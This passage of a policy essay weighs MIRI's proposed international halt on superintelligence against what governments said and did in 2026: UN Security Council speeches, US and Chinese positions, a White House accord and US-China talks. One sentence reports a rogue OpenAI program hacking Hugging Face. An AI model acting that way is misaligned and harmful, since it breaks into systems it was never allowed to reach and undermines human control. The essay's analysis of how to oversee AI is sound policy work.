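MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement doesn't exist. The clearest evidence came on 23 September 2026, when France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, spoke. *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could "lose control of the future to AI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to stop AI from helping to build biological weapons, agree on common safety tests, and work out how to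 verify what models can do.

These requests fall well short of a halt, though both men had called for slower development. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, went further and asked for governments to license the most advanced systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Altman also argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone (Reuters, 2026, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Businesses seldom ask for outside control so publicly, but they could benefit from rules that slowed their competitors.

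The United States refused. The day before, Trump had rejected a "globalist scheme" and compared warnings about AI to predictions of climate disaster, Borenstein reported. At the Council, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global governance structure. He had said much the same a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, so this was a settled position.

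China calls for shared governance of AI, which is very different from a ban. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the September meeting that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have a greater voice. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also said every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and he promoted a new intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai. At another Council debate on 24 November, he defended countries' right to peaceful technology and opposed "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

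Those principles conflict with much of MIRI's plan. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, and China objects to this kind of barrier when the United States imposes it. China also encourages developers to publish their models, which a halt would have to limit. The Chinese government might accept such restrictions if it helped to write them, but it has shown little sign of wanting them in its speeches at the UN.

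Britain's position is in between. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called in September for "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI, and Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that governments couldn't leave safety to the companies. Britain plans to make AI the main subject of its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Common standards could make inspections easier later, but they wouldn't give anyone the power to block a project.

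The Sanders bill in Congress would ban superintelligence without waiting for China and create a Cabinet-level AI department (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Raschka's newer figure is three months, so a pause might now gain even less time. These gaps are rough guides, because Chinese developers might slow down if they could no longer learn from new American models.

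The Trump administration chose voluntary rules instead. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later. The accord may reveal problems that companies would otherwise hide, but it doesn't bind foreign laboratories, and companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

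The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. Before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control.

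US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Even so, these contacts resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan, which starts with joint declarations and hotlines. The contacts don't commit either side to limiting training or admitting inspectors, and the nuclear powers had hotlines for decades while their arsenals grew.

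### What evidence would change people's minds

Before the Security Council met, a rogue OpenAI program had hacked Hugging Face, and Bengio's UN panel had used the incident to examine the risk of losing control of AI. Neither warning persuaded the United States to accept international limits. An accident that killed many people might, but governments could also respond by racing to build AI that would protect them from other countries' systems.

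MIRI, which wants a halt, suggests lifting restrictions after researchers have spent years successfully solving safety problems, experts agree that their methods work, and governments can prevent misuse and monitor any new project. These conditions are demanding but fairly clear, except that nobody has specified how many years or how much agreement would be enough. Supporters should also abandon this kind of ban if a small group built a very capable system on a few ordinary chips, because controlling data centres would no longer prevent much.

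A trial would give the sceptics the most useful evidence. The United States and China could each admit the other's inspectors to one large data centre for a year and secretly attempt some forbidden training there. If the inspectors caught nearly every attempt without stealing secrets, a ban would look much more practical. Governments could also measure whether training costs fell more slowly when laboratories published less. If costs still fell close to threefold a year, that would be strong evidence that the sceptics were right.

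To be reassured, critics who fear the authority itself would need to see powerful members accept limits on their power. For example, the United States might accept a surprise inspection that it had voted against, or a council might let its powers expire on schedule. Supporters ought to take the danger of abuse more seriously if the United States or China used inspections to steal commercial secrets, or treated a rival's ordinary data centre as a secret superintelligence project.

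The White House accord will soon test whether restraint can work without a central authority. Companies could comply with it even if they hired auditors who never object. Voluntary restraint will look stronger if an auditor finds a serious danger and the company delays a profitable model because of it, but the case for binding rules will look stronger if the company releases the model anyway and suffers no penalty.
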